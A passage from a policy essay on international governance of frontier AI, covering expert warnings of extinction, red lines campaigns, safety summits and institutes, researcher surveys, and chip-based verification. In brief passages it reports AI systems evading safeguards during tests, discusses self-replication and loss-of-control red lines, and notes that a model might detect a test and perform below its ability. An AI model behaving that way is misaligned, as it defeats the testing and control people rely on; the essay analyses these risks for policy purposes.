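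The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, released at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, took up this idea. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started it with two partner organisations, and more than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers gave eight examples, including bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on systems that nobody could shut down after losing control of them, and on self-replication, which they credited to the Chinese and American scientists. The organisers did not endorse any particular red line, because they wanted scientists and diplomats to work out the list together.

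The call does not contain the word "extinction". One of the organisers explained that most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed if it had, and that policymakers found the loss of human control more concrete. The organisers of the 2023 statement had instead chosen to include the word and leave out demands.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Finke found that treaties rarely define when they should end. This statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not specify how to measure them.

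The main appeals of 2026 came from inside the AI industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk called for a slowdown, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted to continue at full speed. In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

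| Appeal | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) | Not specified | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Beijing dialogue (March 2024) | Developers and governments | Keep AI from crossing five red lines |
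| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | Governments | Agree on enforceable red lines, still to be chosen, by the end of 2026 |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | Not specified | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | The American government | Support international work on tools for pacing AI development |
| Amodei's proposals (November 2026) | American legislators | Require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

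The pause letter and Amodei's proposals are the easiest to turn into rules, because an inspector could check whether a company had complied. The *Statement on AI Risk* is the hardest, but it was also the easiest for politicians to repeat, because agreeing with it did not commit anyone to do anything.

### Officials quote the statement

Within five months, at least three leaders had cited the May statement. On 12 June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the alarm bells about AI were "deafening" and that its developers were ringing them loudest. He noted that they had compared the risk to nuclear war, and said he would favour an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy. On 13 September von der Leyen read the whole statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament, then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Britain's prime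 minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement on 26 October in the speech announcing an AI safety institute.

These speeches are fairly good evidence that the statement mattered, because each speaker used it to support a particular proposal. But the timing in Britain suggests that Sunak was partly using it as public support for a decision his government had already made. As Kraus notes, the government had announced £100 million in early 2023 for the task force that became the institute. Sunak had also met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 24 May, six days before they signed the statement, so he probably would have heard their warning without it.

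The summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 put AI safety on the official agenda of governments that had never discussed it together. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, recognising the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration does not mention extinction or compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so its wording does not appear to come directly from the May statement.

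### Institutes and a scientific report

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. These are government bodies that test advanced models, for example to find out whether a model would help a novice launch a cyberattack. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched one, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Not all of them worried about extinction. France and India announced theirs without discussing the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI.

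Both original institutes soon had the word "safety" dropped from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tom's Hardware reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security".

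The institutes' work has changed less than their new names suggest. The American centre still mainly evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It gained new work in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. On the outcome scale, the institutes are advisory bodies, because they depend on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a model's release.

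At Bletchley, governments also supported a shared assessment of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. About thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. One of them was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement.

The report is the clearest case of signatories moving from a declaration into an official role, as Haas would expect of an epistemic community. Governments have less control over it than over IPCC reports, because the experts who write it decide what it contains, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. A government can therefore disown it more easily. The United States withheld its support from the second edition in February 2026.

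### From Seoul to New Delhi

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the series, though companies made them rather than states. Sixteen AI companies, including one from China, agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the organisers of the red lines call later pointed out that nothing prevented a company from setting them too high or not setting them.

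Like the pause letter, the Seoul promises would require a developer to stop under certain conditions. But they grew more directly out of safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published in 2023. The influence of the public appeals is hard to separate from that of the companies, especially as the same executives were behind both.

The hosts of the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and focused on investment. Around sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. That June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI in which Kraus found no use of the word "safety".

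Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains only part of governments' shift away from AI safety. France had proposed EU rules for general-purpose AI, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron, warned that the cost of compliance could put the firm out of business. According to Kraus, commercial hopes led governments to give safety less priority within months of agreeing at Bletchley that AI could be catastrophic.

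The organisers of the red lines call hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and organisations, this time including the United States, instead endorsed a voluntary declaration that contained no red lines and dealt mostly with access to AI and its economic benefits.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The extinction statements did not cause the treaty, since a committee began studying the idea in 2019 and negotiations started in 2022, when few officials had heard of extinction risk from AI.

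The treaty deals with harms such as discrimination and interference in elections. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. For all other companies, a party can apply the treaty's rules directly or take its own measures. The United States, one of the first signatories, had sought exemptions for private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

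Parties must report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty has no inspectors. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

### How the statements helped scientists in China

The best-documented effect of the May 2023 statement was in China. Singer and his co-authors interviewed dozens of people and studied Chinese-language sources to find out how China came to have a counterpart to the AI safety institutes. They concluded that the presence of prominent Chinese figures among the statement's signatories and at the Bletchley summit "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth.

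A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University published ethical norms stating that AI should always remain under human control. But officials were then more concerned with keeping politically sensitive content out of AI output. The 2023 statement let Chinese scientists show that leading researchers abroad shared their fear, and at the Bletchley summit they saw other governments founding institutes to address the risks.

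Chinese experts then sought to establish an AI safety institute in China. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. In July the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, in a passage that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity. Several groups competed over the following months to become the institute. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing organisations, made its first public appearance at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

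In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Yao, Xue and their colleagues were norm entrepreneurs, and the foreign declarations gave them standing at home. Singer and colleagues traced the steps between the declarations and the Chinese body, which is better evidence for this than a speech or a matching date. Their evidence does not show that the statement introduced the idea, which the 2021 norms already contained, or that China needed the statement to create such a body. The creation of the British and American institutes may have mattered more, since it gave Chinese experts something to match.

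The association is also weaker than the institutes it resembles. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Some of its member organisations test models, but the association itself does not appear to. Singer and his co-authors suspect that the leadership supported it mainly to have a voice abroad.

The Chinese government announced a Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Both presented AI governance partly as a matter of giving developing countries a fair share of the technology, a theme that hardly appears in the extinction statements.

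### The American objections

One of the Trump administration's several objections to global AI governance concerns innovation. Vance argued in Paris that restrictions on AI would severely hinder one of the most promising inventions in decades. He wanted international rules that would foster the technology rather than stifle it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also criticized existing international efforts. It said that too many had "advocated for burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct promoting cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that others had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape surveillance standards. The plan did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and it supported testing for national security risks.

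The administration also objects to the institutions themselves. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The following February, American diplomats called a UN scientific panel an overreach of the organisation's mandate.

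Kraus thinks two further concerns lie behind these arguments. Some Republicans suspect that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and many officials fear that any restraint would help China. Neither concern addresses the scientists' claim that AI might escape human control.

The government has been more willing to supervise AI at home. In August 2026 it agreed with leading companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish it. An unpublished rule can hardly become a norm, because outsiders cannot tell when someone violates it.

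On 29 September President Trump and company leaders signed a second voluntary agreement, which he did publish. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and create a board committee to review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they agreed to protect against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems.

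Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*; Associated Press). House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles. The signatories accepted that turning its steps into law over time might make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

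The accord is non-binding and national. Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier that month may have helped bring it about, and he repeated at the White House that the risks were real. But the Associated Press describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, five weeks before an election. The accord imposes no slowdown, and at the same meeting Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres.

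### The United Nations panel and dialogue

After his June 2023 remarks, Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI. In September 2024, it recommended that the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. Member states agreed to both that month in the non-binding Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly established them by resolution in August 2025.

The panel has forty members, who serve as individuals for three years. It summarises existing research for governments but does not recommend policies or cover military uses of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries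 had never before taken part in a discussion on AI.

The declarations played some part in this, since Guterres cited the experts' alarm when he first asked for new institutions. But their part is easy to exaggerate. He had already proposed the digital compact in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and many developing countries supported the dialogue to gain access to AI and a say in its rules.

In September 2025, Bengio told the UN Security Council about the experts' call for red lines, a few days after its release. This put the demand before the governments with the most power to act on it. Kratsios responded at the same meeting.

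### Three declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a declaration with the heads of government or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

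The leaders gave their reasons in the text, writing that "leading scientists and executives are warning" that AI could develop faster than people's ability to manage it. This is the most direct evidence since 2023 that expert warnings influenced an intergovernmental declaration. But the sentence before mentions AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems. These incidents may have influenced the leaders more than the warnings did, or made them more willing to believe the warnings.

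By 20 November, 32 states, about one in six UN members, had signed the declaration. The United States and China were not among the original signatories. Two days after the declaration came out, the Security Council met to discuss AI. Guterres said that day that concerns raised by people on the front lines of the technology could not be ignored, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

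The second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November. Its list of supporters grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

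Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut the models down, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little in countries that have no such standards.

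The text lists "model misalignment, including loss of control" among the dangers. Misalignment, meaning AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend, was a specialist term when the pause letter appeared. Its use in a declaration by heads of government suggests that the experts had changed how officials describe the problem. Bengio's organisation LawZero also supported the call.

CeSIA, which started the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The call contains no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign it, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

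Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the third event, a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. He asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing, shared safety measures, basic rules on transparency and help for countries that cannot test models themselves. He noted that leading developers were themselves warning of the risks and said that governments had a responsibility to take them seriously.

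The request is fairly modest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety institutions. The summit's organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome, and the agenda excluded military uses. The United States sent a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected experts from China.

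The summit's closing call to action dealt mainly with investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the Norwegian and Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*, but her own government had helped issue that call.

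Guterres repeated his request to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the framework.

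### The red lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* called for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, they had not reached one and were not negotiating one.

The organisers had also said that smaller steps would count as progress. They suggested that the UN's scientific panel publish a brief on red lines that experts could verify. The panel published a brief in November 2026, but it was about building AI capacity. The organisers also hoped that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing states would issue a joint statement launching talks on a binding treaty.

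The Norwegian and Finnish declaration comes closest to the joint statement. Its signatories want an institution that can enable verification, which the red lines organisers had also proposed, and its capability thresholds resemble red lines. But the signatories asked UN members only to explore the idea. If a model crossed a threshold, states would have to meet, but the declaration does not require the company to stop developing the model in the meantime.

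## How AI differs from the earlier cases

People who warn of extinction from AI have no victims to point to, and they disagree about what governments should forbid. The surgeons who wanted a landmine ban could describe their patients' injuries to a minister, and the chemists who warned about the ozone layer could name the compounds to restrict. Some of the people warning about AI run the companies that build it, whereas the chemists did not make their living selling the compounds. AI researchers also disagree about how great the danger is.

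### What AI researchers think of the danger

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the same question, gives their median answer as 5 percent and their mean as 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports similar results for other versions of the question, including one with a median of 10 percent.

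In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's questions took an existential threat for granted. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also object to asking researchers for forecasts, as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent of the answers named existential risk, and another 4 percent concerned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. In a separate question, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

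The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 percent chance may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. Respondents' worries also varied widely. Even the most common, malicious use by people, made up only 11 percent of the answers, so the 3 percent figure doesn't mean that everyone else dismissed the risk of extinction. Both surveys are old by the standards of the field.

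A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5 percent, or 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. But losses of 100 billion dollars were enough to count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction.

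The experts disagreed about which risks were most worrying. Each chose three, and the most often chosen, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists. They agreed far more on who should act, which the 2023 statement on extinction had not specified. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

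AI experts disagree about how AI might cause catastrophe, whereas the chemists who forecast ozone loss broadly agreed on how chlorine destroys ozone. Governments concluded the ozone treaties despite disagreement about the size of the danger, and official American forecasts of ozone loss fell sharply while they deliberated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that regards AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and another that expects advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own. Of all respondents, 51 percent thought that a drive for self-preservation would emerge. While 77 percent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent called those risks generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

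Field also found that 63 percent of the experts surveyed knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Field concludes that better explanation would help. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and only a tenth of those invited took part.

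In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction from AI, but argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk anyway. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Congress took a similar position on ozone in 1977. Lawyers dispute the principle's exact scope, though, and a government that accepted it would still have to decide which precautions to take.

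### An epistemic community without a common policy

AI researchers as a whole are too divided to be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but the smaller group who work on AI safety may be one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of this group by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit network with its own jargon and many members from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They thought the group had more influence on policy than its size would suggest, and that its members might all come to think alike.

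The group clearly shares values and many beliefs about causes, two of Haas's four requirements. Its standards for judging evidence are less settled. Ahmed and colleagues found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders could check them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with many bold but unsupported claims. Their review probably understates the evidence, because much of the debate takes place outside the journals they searched and their search ended in September 2024, before the incidents that alarmed Norway, Finland and their co-signatories in 2026.

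The group most clearly lacks the fourth requirement, a shared policy aim. Some members want to prohibit superintelligence, while others work for companies trying to build it. The texts they agree on do not address this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not endorse any particular policy, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers what scientists should study. By contrast, Rowland and Molina's supporters could ask for a specific policy, an end to CFCs in spray cans.

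Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, thinks the community had many of the features Haas describes but was pushed aside mainly by great-power competition rather than by its own shortcomings. American officials were receptive under President Biden, until political division, pressure to deregulate and the wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage prevailed. Chinese leaders gave safety researchers official roles but put ideological conformity and national security first. This account fits Ikenberry's finding that experts matter mostly on issues outside the main political fights. It fits less well with 2026, when the Trump administration began arranging tests of frontier models despite the same rivalry. Officials had come to see dangerous AI as a security problem in its own right, so competition with China no longer worked only against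 safety.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Tobacco companies defended themselves by saying that more research was needed. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives instead used talk about the end of civilisation to make discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and to present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, but did not pause. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

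The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no evidence of a plan and doesn't claim that executives met to make one. The opposition to the Act's rules for general-purpose AI also had a simpler explanation. Mistral's co-founder complained about the cost of compliance, an argument that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

A Californian bill of 2024 is a better test of whether the warnings were a way to avoid regulation. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues note that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill, so the organisation that had published the most famous warning, the statement on extinction, was seeking regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed the statement, and the governor vetoed the bill. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*,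 observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

Defenders of the executives reply that companies normally play down the harm their products do, as DuPont did, so a company's warnings about its own product should be believed more readily than its reassurances. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But such warnings can attract investors, who may conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful.

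The policies a company asks for are therefore better evidence of its motives than the risks it warns about. The executives gave up nothing by signing one sentence in May 2023. The legislation that Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026 could hurt Anthropic's business considerably, since it would restrict the company's own training runs. But it would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and a rich company can afford outside testing more easily than a new one can. A warning can also be true when it serves the company's interests. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes when it gave up CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

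The charge applies least to people without a company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do not run companies that sell frontier models, and Bengio has asked for far stricter limits than the executives have.

### Naming what to forbid

A government that accepts the warning still has to decide what to prohibit. *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas that Chesterman reviews, compares several possibilities. Maas is sceptical of banning techniques, because most also have harmless uses or do not correspond to any particular harm. Red lines have worked better in the past, but their drafters have to specify the harm. Maas prefers to focus on what AI systems can do.

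| What a rule would limit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | Using a model to train its successor | The same method can produce harmless systems |
| A capability | Copying itself to other computers without permission | Tests can miss an ability that the model has |
| A use | Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | It does not cover harm that no user intended |
| An input | Training with more than a set amount of computing power | Better methods reduce the amount needed |

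Rules about use are the easiest to write, and Chesterman thinks the one on nuclear launch is gaining support. They resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a weapon by its owner's purpose. Defining violations by purpose does not work for loss of control, because a company whose AI escaped would have intended it for research or customer service, and the AI would have counted as permitted until it was too late.

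To make the proposed red line against self-replication checkable, drafters would first have to separate forbidden copying from the backups that every company makes. They would then need a standard test, such as giving the model access to a closed network and seeing whether it could set up a working copy on another machine, and a success rate above which the model would fail the test. Somebody independent would have to run the test with enough access to the model, and the rule would have to state what the company must do if the model failed. Even then, the test could prove a dangerous ability much more easily than it could rule one out, because a model that didn't copy itself might manage it with better tools or further training, or might have detected the test and performed below its ability.

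### Counting chips

Because of these problems, many researchers favour regulating computing power instead. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to treat these chips somewhat as nuclear inspectors treat uranium and plutonium.

Monitoring could begin with manufacturers reporting every advanced chip they sold. Owners would report where the chips were, and inspectors would visit large data centres to count them. Companies would also declare big training runs in advance, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the data centres' electricity use and with records from the chips.

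Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the cap would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need around 29,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. But if researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the operations, 2,900 chips would do. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

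Hatz lists other ways chips differ from uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden store. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, and controls on chips do little to recover them. Inspectors would also have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, without learning a company's secrets. Chemical weapons inspectors solved a similar problem by letting hosts cover equipment, but no one has tried a method for computer code under a treaty.

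Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied how governments checked nuclear arms agreements. He thinks they could reduce the difficulties of checking AI agreements to a level they have handled before if they concentrate on chips and develop the technical methods early. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, which shows that a government can control the supply to some extent. But such measures are fragile. Chesterman recounts that the Biden administration adopted rules on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce them.

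### Does a new institution need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act swiftly, as they did on ozone. He is more worried about climate change, where action remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem. He sees neither consensus nor much willingness to coordinate on AI.

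International institutions have tended to follow crises, but only loosely. The IAEA was founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the far more ambitious Baruch Plan failed while the memory of the bombing was fresh. Ozone is only a partial exception, since governments agreed on a framework before anybody reported the ozone hole but agreed on limits only afterwards. The hole had no identifiable victims, but it had some of the effect of a crisis because people could see it. The IPCC depended even less on a crisis, as officials had asked for such a panel before the American drought of 1988. Perhaps governments will create a body that advises them without a crisis, but will accept a body that can constrain them only after one. That would fit AI so far, which has scientific panels but no inspectorate.

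Frightening events that fall short of disaster may also lead governments to act. Chesterman notes that fears about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were changing official attitudes in mid-2026. Those fears prompted the Trump administration's voluntary reviews of frontier models.

Without victims, campaigners have to persuade the public with an argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

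Trippenbach and colleagues believe people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they can't connect to their own lives. Nuclear war was just as abstract, but they point out that millions of people in the 1950s and 1960s remembered bombed cities. They also found that around 60 percent of Americans and Europeans say in polls that AI escaping control concerns them, though it ranks below other problems.

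The experiment measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards, and a theme that ranks last can still persuade many people. Its results, however, agree with web search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after reports of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

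Campaigners who talk about jobs and children to create demand for regulation, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, might get regulation of the wrong thing. The campaign against fallout ended in a treaty that moved nuclear tests underground but did little to slow the arms race. Parents angry about chatbots may likewise get age limits and warning labels, which would do nothing about a model that can copy itself. Warnings of extinction have at least reached the officials who could negotiate broader limits, even if they have left most voters unmoved.

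### A handful of states and companies

An agreement on frontier AI would need far fewer participants than one on greenhouse gases. The companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, and the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, notably in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Chesterman writes that a small number of firms hold the main chokepoints, which are "controlled by a handful of men". A few governments could therefore settle most of the problem among themselves, much as a treaty on CFCs had to deal with only a few dozen factories.

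The same concentration means that a single refusal can make a limit ineffective. The landmine ban did some good without the United States and China, but if either stayed out of a limit on frontier AI, its companies could keep building systems that other countries had given up, and a loss of control would affect those countries too. The states that signed the Norwegian and Finnish declaration could not make frontier AI safe just by following it themselves. They can test models before allowing them into their own markets, which gives a large market such as the EU some influence over foreign companies, but a company can still train a model and use it elsewhere.

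Treaties also bind states, while companies decide what to build and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their digital laws consistent with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. Chesterman sees this as a shift of power into private hands. He may overstate the shift, since the United States and China can both order their companies to stop, and American export controls have already cost chipmakers sales. The two governments' unwillingness to give such an order is the greater obstacle.

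The number of participants will not stay small, because every released set of weights and every cheaper training method adds to the number of people who could build or run a dangerous system. If only a few states are critical now, negotiators have a reason to hurry. Other states may be suspicious, however, because a bargain among the leaders could keep them permanently behind.

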